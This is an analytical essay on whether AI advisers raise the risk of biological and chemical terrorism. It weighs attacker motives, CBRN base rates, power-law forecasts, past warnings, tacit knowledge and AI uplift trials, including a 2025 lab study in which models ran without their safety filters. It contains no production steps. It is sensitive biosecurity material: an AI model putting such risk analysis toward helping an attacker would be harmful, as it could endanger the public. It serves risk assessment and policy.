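CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11* reports that lone actors now dominate terrorism in the United States, partly because the government has made it much harder for foreign organisations to attack. Lone actors are generally less capable than groups because they lack training and support. An AI adviser could replace some of that support. However, CSIS portrays many of them as in acute personal crisis, with mental illness or long isolation, which fits the objection about patience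 that Amodei raised against his own view. But a few lone attackers have prepared for a year or more, as Anders Breivik did before his 2011 attacks in Norway.

### Do attackers simply prefer guns and bombs?

Such attacks may also be rare because capable people have considered biological weapons and chosen something else. Biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience told Olvera in interviews that biological weapons are hard to make and work badly as weapons. An attacker cannot aim a virus or decide when it will spread, and cannot vaccinate his own side without revealing the plan. For almost any goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable.

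Tucker had earlier given political reasons for the same restraint. A group with a concrete aim such as national independence would alienate its supporters and risk severe repression if it killed indiscriminately. Members who objected on moral grounds might go to the police. Tucker also cited unfamiliarity with the technology.

Supporters of this view can again cite Omar Mateen, who shot and killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. The anthrax letters killed five, so an attacker choosing between the two methods by death toll would choose a shooting.

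But the comparison is poor evidence of how attackers choose. Mateen could not have made anthrax, so he never had that choice. Ivins could presumably have bought a gun, but if the FBI was right, he used anthrax, which he worked with. People may well prefer familiar weapons, but which weapons are familiar depends on the person, and a patient AI adviser could make others more familiar.

Groups that had some choice of weapons are better evidence. Al-Qaeda wanted unconventional weapons and had technically educated members, yet the five attacks that Bergen and Pandey studied all used explosives or hijacked aircraft. The Islamic State had a chemical programme and still relied on guns and explosives for the Paris attacks. Simple methods can also be harder to detect. On New Year's Day 2025, Shamsud-Din Jabbar killed 14 people in New Orleans by driving into a crowd. CSIS notes that using a vehicle,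 after radicalising alone, gave the authorities fewer chances to discover his plan, though it also made the attack far less destructive than the September 2001 attacks.

Aum fits this explanation badly. It kept returning to biological weapons after they had failed, and a cult that hopes to bring on the end of the world has no outside supporters to alienate. Tucker listed several kinds of attackers who might not share the usual restraint, including apocalyptic sects and radical ecologists who think the human population must shrink. A preference for reliable weapons can explain why most violent groups avoid biological weapons, but it gives much less assurance that these attackers would.

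### What happens if expertise becomes cheap?

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If lack of expertise has been the main obstacle, making expertise easy to get should lead to more attempts with chemical and biological weapons, and the attackers should be less educated and more often alone. Amodei similarly expects that once the limits on ability are gone, "a substantial population of people with the motivation to kill but lower ability" would begin killing.

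If attackers mostly prefer familiar methods, AI should lead to better-planned shootings and bombings but little change in the choice of weapons. Olvera herself argues that the planning help AI could offer a bioterrorist is just as useful to a bomber, so it doesn't yet do much to change which weapon is more attractive.

But readily available expertise could weaken the preference itself. Attackers avoid biological weapons partly because they cost too much, take too long and usually fail. An adviser that made them work more often would remove part of the reason for choosing a gun. Other reasons would remain, since advice can't help an attacker recall a contagious disease or win his supporters' approval for using one. Amodei accepts that biological attacks may infect the attacker, are hard to direct at particular people, and don't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent men. But he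 and Olvera think this could change if technology made more selective pathogens possible.

Preference and lack of expertise can also both limit the number of attackers. Suppose that only 1 in 100 of the willing people in the earlier illustration would choose a biological weapon even if they could make one. There would then be one capable attacker after AI instead of 100, and 0.0005 before AI instead of 0.05, so the increase would still be 2,000 times. Someone who accepts the preference explanation can therefore agree that AI multiplies the risk and still think the risk is small. Much of the disagreement between AI researchers and biosecurity practitioners may arise because one side is talking about the increase in risk and the other about its level.

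Imitation complicates both predictions. Amodei observes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooters in the 1990s and 2000s, although no new technology caused the change. Murderers seem to copy whatever kind of murder is in fashion. This fits poorly with his use of school shootings to show what happens when a crime takes little ability. Guns were available for decades before such shootings became common, so ability, though necessary, didn't determine when they spread.

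If biological attacks followed the same pattern, there might be none for years after they became feasible, then several soon after the first one to attract wide attention. Amodei himself would bet that no attack will come immediately after the ability becomes widespread. That is reasonable, but it means a few years without an attack would hardly count against him. Failed plots would be more informative. If scarce expertise has been the main protection, the police should start to catch more people who, like the ricin plotters, have no scientific training, but whose plans are much closer to working.

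## How often do such attacks happen, and how good have forecasts been?

Recognizing that AI is making such plots more common requires knowing how common they were before. That earlier frequency is a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in a defined period or population. It is hard to decide which events count as the same kind. Statisticians call the chosen group a reference class, and the base rate for mass-casualty attacks varies greatly depending on which class is chosen.

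### Choosing what to count

The widest class is all terrorist attacks. The Global Terrorism Database (GTD), maintained by the research centre START at the University of Maryland, holds more than 200,000 attacks from 1970 to 2021, or about 4,000 a year (Our World in Data, *Number of terrorist attacks*). The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026 Briefing*, a separate count, lists 2,944 attacks and 5,582 deaths for 2025. Very few attacks use unconventional weapons. Ouvry, a company that makes protective clothing, found 344 chemical and 36 biological attacks among 201,183 in the GTD, or less than 0.2%.

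Attacks that kill more than 100 people happen at least once a year on average. This estimate is based on *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012), which analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. Of these, 994 killed at least ten people, and the curve fitted to those 994 implies that about 40 killed more than 100. The true number is probably higher, because the curve predicts only about one attack with between 182 and 189 deaths in those 40 years, while Johnston's private list of the deadliest attacks includes at least four.

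START also keeps a database of CBRN events. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) counts 593 events between 1990 and June 2024 in which non-state actors, nearly all with an ideological motive, used or planned to use such weapons. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, about eight a year. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma et al., 2025) found 353 chemical incidents in the GTD, about seven a year.

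The narrowest class, CBRN attacks that killed more than 100 people, has at most one member. All the biological events in START's database from 1990 to 2020 killed 19 people in total, according to *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). For chemical attacks, Castro-Delgado and colleagues list the highest death toll for each type of chemical. The only toll above 65 is 200, from an incident in which the chemical could not be classified.

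That incident is the end of a Ugandan doomsday cult in March 2000. Hundreds of its followers died in a church fire, and police found hundreds more bodies on the cult's other properties. Medical examiners concluded that most of this second group had been poisoned, but the forensic work was poor, and an anthropologist who later investigated disputed the finding. The dead were also the cult's own members, as at Jonestown in Guyana, where more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple died in 1978, most of them by poison. A threat model about attacks on the public would exclude both cases, although they would top a count of people killed with chemicals by non-state actors.

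| Reference class | Count | Years | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terrorist attacks | More than 200,000 | 1970–2021 | About 4,000 | Our World in Data |
| Attacks that killed more than 100 | 40 or more (estimate) | 1968–2007 | At least 1 | Calculated from Clauset and Woodard |
| CBRN attacks and attempts | 284 | 1990 to mid-2024 | About 8 | Binder |
| CBRN attacks that killed more than 100 | 0 or 1 | 1990–2020 | 0 to 0.03 | Castro-Delgado and colleagues; Tin and colleagues |

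The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 100,000, and neither is the correct base rate for AI-enabled threats. The first row has plenty of data, but nearly all of it is about guns and bombs, and there is almost no data on the events that worry people most, which the last row covers.

Most CBRN attacks are small, which weakens the third row as a compromise. The 284 attacks in Binder's count killed at least 546 people, or about 1.9 each, which is also the average for all terrorist attacks in 2025. The rate has also varied, with surges from Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. No year since 2017 has had more than ten CBRN events of any kind, including plots. In the GTD, chemical incidents fell from 32 in 2016 to between three and five a year in 2020 and 2021. An analyst who averaged the years 2014 to 2017 would get a much higher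 base rate than one who started in 2018.

### What the databases miss

The GTD's definitions exclude violence by states, lawful warfare, personal disputes and crime for profit, and its data for 1993 are missing. START also changed how it collected the data several times, and warns that this may partly explain differences in the number of attacks before and after 1997, 2008 and 2012.

Other gaps come from secrecy. Binder's team used only public sources, so its count depends on what governments and newspapers choose to report. The United States accounts for 21% of the events, and Binder thinks the openness of American courts probably explains why so many of the known individual attackers come from there. China's government, by contrast, reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two others from 1990 to 2024. Those figures probably reflect what officials decided to publish more than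 what happened.

Plots that never became attacks are even harder to count. They make up 309 of the 593 events, but those are only the ones that became public. Binder knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned. In 12 of them, the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack, and he suspects that other successful bombers and gunmen may have considered CBRN weapons first without anybody finding out. If so, more people have wanted such weapons than any database shows. Stopping a CBRN plot early may also just lead the plotters to use bombs instead.

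Attacks that nobody notices, like Aum's in 1990, enter a database only if the group later attracts attention by other means.

Leaving out ordinary criminals may matter more for AI risk than any of the issues above. START's separate database of individual CBRN attackers, which includes criminals, lists 12 people who each killed at least five others, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. A count limited to terrorists therefore omits the deadliest individuals and understates how much harm people with little training have done.

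Even the death toll is uncertain. Binder gives 546 deaths up to 2024, whereas Tin and colleagues give 980 up to 2020 from an earlier version of the same database. The totals probably differ because Binder counts only people killed by the chemical or biological agent, while Tin and colleagues also count those killed by explosions or gunfire in the same attacks.

Most of these gaps shrink as attacks get larger. A hundred poisoning deaths in a city would be hard to hide, although a deliberate disease outbreak might pass for a natural one. The databases are therefore most reliable for mass-casualty attacks, which have been very rare, and least reliable for attempts.

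### Heavy tails and the odds of another 11 September

One way to estimate the chance of a very large attack is to use the pattern among smaller ones. Death tolls from attacks follow what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most events are small but a few very large ones account for much of the total harm. In Clauset and Woodard's data, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack, a set of truck bombings in Iraq in 2007 that killed about 500.

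Clauset and Woodard wanted to know whether an attack as large as that of 11 September was a freak. They first removed it from the data, so that it could not influence the answer. They then took the attacks that killed at least ten people and fitted a curve called a power law. On this curve, the chance that such an attack kills at least x people is:

(x ÷ 10)^(−1.4)

Each doubling of the death toll makes an attack about 2.6 times as rare. That may sound like a steep fall, but for a quantity like height, each doubling would make a case rarer by a factor of billions. For 2,749 deaths, the figure the database gives for New York, the chance is about 1 in 2,600. There were 994 attacks in the tail, so:

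expected number of attacks this large = 994 ÷ 2,600 ≈ 0.38

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−0.38) ≈ 32%

This version treats the fitted curve as exact. Their main method allows for error by drawing 10,000 random samples from the data, fitting a curve to each and averaging the results. It gave 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 20% to 40%. When they also estimated where the tail begins, the result rose to 35% and the interval widened to 18% to 67%. Two other types of curve, which fitted the data about as well, gave 19% and 11%. Their published range for at least one such attack somewhere in the world between 1968 and 2007 is therefore 11% to 35%, which makes such an attack unlikely but not extraordinary.

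The true uncertainty is wider than that range, because the estimate again depends on the choice of reference class. Using the GTD instead of the main database gave an estimate of 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. For attacks in rich countries alone, fitting the curve to all deadly attacks gave 3%, while fitting it only to those with ten or more deaths gave about 22%.

The method also assumes that attacks are independent of one another and that the process behind them stays the same. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that several statisticians questioned this when the paper appeared. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objected to predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard concede much of this. They think the assumption holds well enough for the whole world over a few decades but is unlikely to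 hold in the long term, and they expect technology, among other things, to change.

For 2012 to 2021, they also put the chance of another attack as large as the one in New York at 19% to 46% if deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year. The chance was 4% to 12% with 400 attacks a year and 64% to 94% with 10,000. No attack that large happened, even though Tin, Hertelendy and colleagues (2021) note that deaths from terrorism peaked in 2014. This is some evidence against the highest estimates, but it barely tests the middle ones, because an event with a 46% chance still probably won't happen.

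For chemical and biological weapons, the estimate was 2.3% over the 40 years (with an interval from zero to 8.5%), or about 0.06% a year. Clauset and Woodard urge strong caution about using such figures to predict the future. Extending the curve to larger attacks needs even more caution. It puts the annual chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, with any weapon, at about 0.16%, but nothing in the data is near that size. The curve also describes mostly bombings and shootings, not contagious diseases.

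### Thirty-one years without a hundred deaths

A simpler calculation uses only the absence of large attacks. Excluding the Ugandan cult, no non-state chemical or biological attack seems to have killed 100 people since the Tokyo attack in 1995. The databases end between 2020 and 2024, but Peter Bergen's September 2026 review in CTC Sentinel also describes the weapons used since 2001 as crude and says they killed few people.

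Suppose that such attacks happen at random with a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in 31 years is then:

e^(−31r)

The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, 31r must equal about 3, which gives:

r = 3 ÷ 31 ≈ 0.097, or about 10% a year

At any higher rate, 31 quiet years would have been a surprise. Lower rates are all compatible with the record, as the table shows.

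| Yearly rate | Chance of no such attack in 31 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 73% |
| 3% | 39% |
| 10% | 4.5% |

The record therefore rules out very little. A quiet period was likely at an annual rate of either 0.1% or 1%, and the evidence favours the lower rate by only 97 to 73, or about 1.3 to 1. It would take more than 330 years without an attack to favour it by 20 to 1. Yet the difference is large for a government, because the chance of at least one attack over 50 years is about 5% at the lower rate and about 39% at the higher one.

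Counting the deaths in a remote Ugandan district as an attack, which is disputed, would by itself raise the upper bound by half, to about 15% a year.

The assumption of a constant rate is more troubling, because AI might change that rate. Rates can change fast when a technology becomes easy to use. Kempkey and colleagues cite drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels, which rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. An analyst who had forecast perfectly up to 2020 by assuming a constant rate would have been wrong by a factor of more than 20 the next year. Drones are much easier to use than biological weapons, so these figures don't predict how often biological attacks will happen. But they show that a long quiet period is weak evidence about the future once the conditions behind it have gone.

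If AI began to change the rate of chemical and biological attacks at the start of 2024, only the last three years are evidence about the new rate. The same calculation then gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 3, or an average of one attack a year. The reasons for thinking the actual rate is lower come from what people know about the difficulty of such attacks and the number of people who want to carry them out, not from three years without an attack.

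### Forecasts after Tokyo and after 2001

In the first wave of predictions, shortly after the Tokyo attack, many experts argued that Aum had broken a taboo and that other groups would soon imitate it. Others expected terrorists to stay with conventional weapons. Bale and Ackerman looked back some years later in *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats* and concluded that neither side had been entirely right. Attacks had not increased much, but more groups seemed to be planning them, and the authorities had recently stopped several apparent plots.

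Two more decades of data show that the first camp was partly right. Other groups used chemical weapons, but they were mostly unlike Aum. At least 122 of the 284 attacks in Binder's count, or 43%, took place in or near an active insurgency, in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria. Those attackers were mostly fighters in a war, whereas the debate after Tokyo had centred on terrorists. No later chemical attack injured as many people as the one in Tokyo. The first camp was less accurate about biological weapons, as the database records no attack or attempted attack with a living organism since 2011.

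The attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed set off a second wave. Dick Cheney, the American vice president, travelled with a full biohazard suit. That November, Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". Officials also feared that Iraq might give such weapons to terrorists, and this was a main argument for the invasion of 2003. Iraq turned out to have none. Bergen puts the war's death toll at some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. He adds that the war helped to create al-Qaeda in Iraq, which set off the chemical bombs of 2006 and 2007. Acting on a false forecast therefore helped to bring about a milder form of what officials had feared.

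In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published a survey of 85 specialists in security and weapons proliferation. From their answers, the survey put the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack somewhere in the world at up to 50% within five years and up to 70% within ten. For a nuclear explosion alone, the average answer was about 29% over ten years.

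The survey's accuracy depends on whether attacks by states count. By 2015 no terrorist had set off a nuclear weapon or killed 100 members of the public with a chemical or biological one, so the survey looks badly inflated as a forecast of terrorism. But in August 2013, within the survey's ten-year period, Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus. If that attack counts, 70% looks like a reasonable forecast.

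### Do the misses discredit today's warnings?

A single forecast that does not come true is weak evidence against the forecaster. If the chance of a nuclear explosion was 29%, nothing would happen about seven times out of ten. A run of misses is more informative. If the chance of a non-state chemical or biological attack that killed 100 people had been 70% a decade, the chance of 31 years without one would have been only about 2%. At 30% a decade, it would have been about a third. The record is therefore a good reason to reject the most alarming past forecasts, but not the moderate ones.

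Prevention also makes the forecasters' record harder to judge. Tin and colleagues report that by 2014 American federal spending on biodefence was nearly 11 times what it had been at the time of the anthrax letters. Police stopped many of the plots in START's database. The warnings may have helped to secure funding for the prevention that made them look exaggerated. But prevention can't fully explain the low death tolls, since Aum and the Islamic State both carried out chemical attacks that killed fairly few people. It would also be too convenient if forecasters could cite prevention whenever an attack they predicted didn't happen.

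The worst error of the period was an underestimate. In the spring and summer of 2001 the CIA repeatedly warned that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack, but senior officials were preoccupied with hostile states and discounted the danger. Bergen quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1962 of a tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". After 2001 some of the same officials overestimated the chance of a chemical or biological attack, and seem to have treated whatever was most frightening as probable. Because they erred in both directions, their record gives no simple rule for correcting the next forecast.

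The failure of earlier warnings counts more heavily against today's if both rest on the same reasoning. Some of the earlier arguments were about motives, such as the claim that a taboo on using mass-casualty weapons had been broken, or about states that might supply terrorists. The failure of those predictions has little bearing on whether an AI system can replace an expert. But Laqueur, around 2000, and Danzig, in 2011, warned that such weapons were becoming easier to acquire. Their warnings closely resemble the current argument, and the mass killings they feared have not happened. Anyone who makes the argument again should be able to explain what is different this time.

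Bergen answers that the alarm now comes from the leaders of AI companies rather than from politicians, so it feels to him like reality and not hype. This is a weak reason, because those leaders know their systems better than anyone but have no special knowledge of terrorists, and a company may gain from having people think its products are powerful. Tests of what the systems can do are better evidence than who gives the warning.

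Such tests can at most show how much AI multiplies the base rate of attacks, and that base rate is unknown. If AI tripled a rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one attack in ten years would rise from about 1% to 3%. If it tripled a rate of 1% a year, the chance would rise from about 10% to 26%. Two analysts who agree about AI's effect but assume these different base rates would therefore give ten-year estimates that differ by a factor of nearly nine.

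Attempts are more frequent than disasters, so a change should show up in attempts first. Binder's data show no increase in CBRN plots up to June 2024, but they end a year before the measurements that led Amodei to write about a doubling or tripling of the likelihood of success.

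## Is hands-on skill still a barrier when AI can give advice?

AI makes novices several times better at written biology tasks, but in the largest published laboratory trial, held in the summer of 2025, it made no clear difference to how many of them finished the work. Some biosecurity specialists attribute this gap to a lack of hands-on skill, which they also believe caused Aum Shinrikyo's failures. Others think hands-on skill matters less than people assume, and that the AI systems of 2025 gave too much bad advice.

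### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to pass on in writing, predates the debate about weapons. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces it to Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi. Hayek, an economist, argued in 1945 that buyers and sellers act on local understanding that they often can't put fully into words. Polanyi argued in 1966 that scientists depend on know-how handed down through tradition and practice.

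*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, October 2026), an article from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but that is usually unwritten or hard to find. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members each know part of the job.

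An AI system should help most with the know-how that experts could write down but haven't. It can't practise for anyone, though it may help a beginner see what went wrong and so learn faster. It might also replace a missing colleague as an adviser, but somebody would still have to do the colleague's share of the work.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. If tacit knowledge means only what nobody can put into words, anything an AI system explains well was never tacit, and the question is how much knowledge can't be explained. Many writers use the term more loosely, for almost everything a trained biologist knows and a beginner doesn't. Revill and Jefferson call the concept "somewhat slippery" and argue that information technology has already eroded parts of it.

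Jia and colleagues think the loose usage makes the barrier look higher than it is. They estimate that people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks but need years to develop expert judgement, and they believe an attacker might get by with the basic skills. They note that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology in 2022 and that even school pupils do competent laboratory work. But most of those students had teachers, working laboratories and plenty of time. Their success is good evidence that ordinary people can learn such skills, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could do so alone and in secret. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues nearly the opposite, that these skills come from hands-on mentoring, which reading cannot replace.

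### Did a lack of skill stop Aum?

Rosenau named two technical obstacles that any group like Aum would face: getting hold of a dangerous strain and spreading it effectively. He thought the second demanded great skill. He also raised an obstacle that has little to do with hands-on skill. He suspected that cults are among the organisations least suited to such work, because a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement.

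The cult's better results with chemistry seem to support the skill explanation, but they may also reflect who ran each programme. A chemist can do much of the work by following a recipe, whereas someone growing an organism has to keep it alive and notice when something has gone wrong. Danzig's team drew much the same contrast in concluding that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists. But Aum's programmes were run by one chemist and one virologist, and only the chemist, Tsuchiya, was working in his own field, so comparing them can't separate the difficulty of the subject from the suitability of the person.

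Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that what she calls intangible factors, such as how well an organisation's scientists share what they know, held back large state programmes as well as South Africa's smaller one and Aum's. Her 2014 book covers the American, Soviet, Iraqi, South African and Aum programmes. In a review of the book, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) writes that audiences at his talks almost always ask why there has been no large biological attack if the weapons are so easy to make. He had never been satisfied with his own answer, but he found hers convincing.

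If governments with large budgets and professional staff struggled, Aum's trouble was probably not just a cult's incompetence. But the comparison is limited because armies wanted weapons that would work reliably in war, which is a higher standard than a terrorist needs to meet. The American and Soviet programmes also eventually produced weapons, so at least for a rich state, these factors mostly make a programme slower and more expensive rather than prevent it from succeeding.

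Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy makes these problems worse, because members of a covert programme, such as Aum's small inner circle, can't talk freely to other experts. This could be a reason to worry about AI, since an AI adviser would let a secretive group ask for help without letting another person into the plot. But in an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, she says that new tools, including AI, do not remove the barrier, because people need new kinds of expertise to solve the problems the tools create. The 2025 laboratory trial gave her some support, as many novices could not tell when the AI was wrong.

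### The case that written advice is enough

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments should stop treating tacit knowledge as a protection. In their view, much of what people call tacit knowledge breaks down into smaller abilities that a person, and therefore an AI system, can describe in words. RAND published their paper in December 2025, though its own 2024 study had found no significant benefit from AI.

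Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, eight with a bomb in Oslo and 69 in a gun attack on a youth camp. He had no real scientific training. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* says that he relied heavily on online sources and completed a long and technically demanding project alone, from the first idea to a working bomb. Brent and McKelvey assert that this work was easily more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses.

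Breivik's case refutes the strongest version of the opposing view, that nobody can do such work without a teacher. But his own notes show that written instructions were not enough for him. He had to choose between alternatives, deal with practical constraints and repeatedly solve problems he hadn't expected. He acquired tacit knowledge by practising, so the case is better evidence that a persistent man can teach himself the skill than that he can do without it. An AI adviser might have shortened the process, but it's hard to say more because he succeeded without one.

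Success with explosives may not be strong evidence about biology. Even if Brent and McKelvey's claim about complexity is true, biological work could still be harder to learn from a text, because it may depend more on unwritten skill. A five-step procedure that relies on an experienced eye can be harder to write down than one with 100 steps. Living material also varies from day to day in ways that chemicals mostly don't.

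Brent and McKelvey's choice of cases limits the conclusion further. In the abstract of a June 2025 draft, they describe them as cases of people without formal expertise who "successfully carried out complex technical tasks". If one self-taught attacker in 50 managed such a project, selecting only successes would turn up that one and miss the other 49. Estimating how often text suffices requires counting the failures too, and some are on record, such as the second group of London bombers in July 2005, whose bombs killed nobody.

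Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about producing a virus, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance. This is direct evidence about the quality of the advice, but they held the conversations themselves and knew enough to judge the answers. An experiment with beginners would be needed to test whether they could get the same advice, recognise it as sound and carry it out.

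### Results on paper

Experiments on uplift measure at least three things: whether people can answer questions correctly, whether they can write a workable plan, and whether they can finish the work in a laboratory. The evidence that AI helps is much clearer for the first two than for the third.

The 2024 studies were about planning. Besides RAND's comparison, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found small improvements in accuracy with AI access that were not statistically significant. Both studies used models that are too old to provide much evidence about current ones.

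By early 2025, AI systems were beating specialists at written questions. Righetti, in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on practical questions in their own specialties. Novices can gain some of this ability by using AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with those who had only the internet, on eight sets of questions. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets for which there were expert scores, they beat experts who had only the internet. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting full use out of them.

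For planning, the clearest recent result comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Non-experts who used AI to write a plan for a laboratory procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are not the same as chances. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible plan. Their odds were then 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the AI group's were:

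0.25 × 4.7 ≈ 1.18

which corresponds to a chance of 1.18 ÷ 2.18, or about 54%. In that case AI would have made a feasible plan 2.7 times as likely, not 4.7 times. That is still a large effect.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that laboratory trials with novices before 2025 were rare, and had ten participants or fewer or lasted only a short time. Their own trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

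Participants worked alone, without instruction, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks used low-risk materials, and three of them formed a core sequence that stood in for making a virus. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person doesn't show that AI made people less likely to finish. So few people finished that the result is consistent with AI cutting the chance of finishing by three quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between.

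Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. It also got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They planned this analysis only after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it makes better use of the data.

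| What people had to do | Source | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | Zhang | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Write a feasible plan | UK AI Security Institute | 4.7 times the odds |
| Succeed at a typical laboratory task | Hong and colleagues | About 1.4 times as likely; could be no benefit |
| Complete the core laboratory sequence | Hong and colleagues | 5.2% against 6.6%; no significant difference |

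Amodei said that by mid-2025 AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas. The interval around the estimate for a typical task, 0.74 to 2.62, includes a doubling but not a tripling, at least for the average novice doing laboratory work.

The result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had predicted it. They had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. Their error was mostly about how hard the work is, because 27% is only 2.25 times 12%, and the trial can't rule out an effect of that relative size. But if about 6.6% of novices can finish without AI, then even the top of the interval gives:

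6.6% × 2.62 ≈ 17%

That is well below the 27% they had forecast.

### Who succeeded?

The organisers expected one of the tasks to be hard because biologists usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group and 69% of the AI group managed it. Jia and colleagues are therefore right that a motivated student with a computer can learn at least some of what specialists call tacit knowledge.

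The other two core tasks were hard for both groups. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 16% of the AI group and 18% of the internet group succeeded at one, and 18% and 12% at the other. If success at these two tasks had been unrelated, we would expect this many people to manage both:

AI group: 77 × 0.16 × 0.18 ≈ 2.2

internet group: 76 × 0.18 × 0.12 ≈ 1.6

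That makes about four people in all, but nine did it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a few novices were much better at this work than the rest, whether from talent, care or persistence. The average effect of AI on novices may therefore matter less than its effect on the most capable few. The threat also depends on whether those few are among the people who want to attack, which a trial with paid volunteers cannot measure.

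It's also unclear whether using AI more helps people more. The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in one of their tasks and didn't find it. The institute had published few details of its studies, so Hong and colleagues' larger trial deserves more weight for now. Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because keen participants probably ask more questions and work harder.

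Over the eight weeks, participants who had AI came to think it less helpful, while those who lacked it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. This fits the idea that people learn physical skills more easily by watching someone than by reading, although a novice can also find videos without a mentor.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

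The trial seemed to show that the novices had good advice but lacked the skill to carry it out. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials for one of the hard tasks, 56 seemed to have chosen correctly, but only 12 of those 56 succeeded. On those numbers, about four in five failed at the lab work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, challenged this reading in November 2026. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND went through participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked at all. The success rate of the hands-on part then looks quite different:

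original reading: 12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%

reanalysis: 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

The models had often given wrong advice, and the novices had no way to tell. So at least in this task, part of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill was bad planning, which better models could fix. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12.

That figure is probably too high. People who found a workable plan despite bad advice were presumably more able than the others, and might also have done better in the lab. The internet group did about as badly at this task, even though it had no AI model to mislead it. More than half of the novices with a workable plan still got no result. The reanalysis attributes some of the failures to the models' advice rather than to poor hands-on skill, but a sizeable practical barrier remains.

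The trial also weakens Brent and McKelvey's case, which was based on 2024 models. They found that those models could give accurate guidance, but newer models in the trial often failed to, probably in part because beginners asked vaguer questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poor questions much worse than 2026 models do.

### What has changed since 2025?

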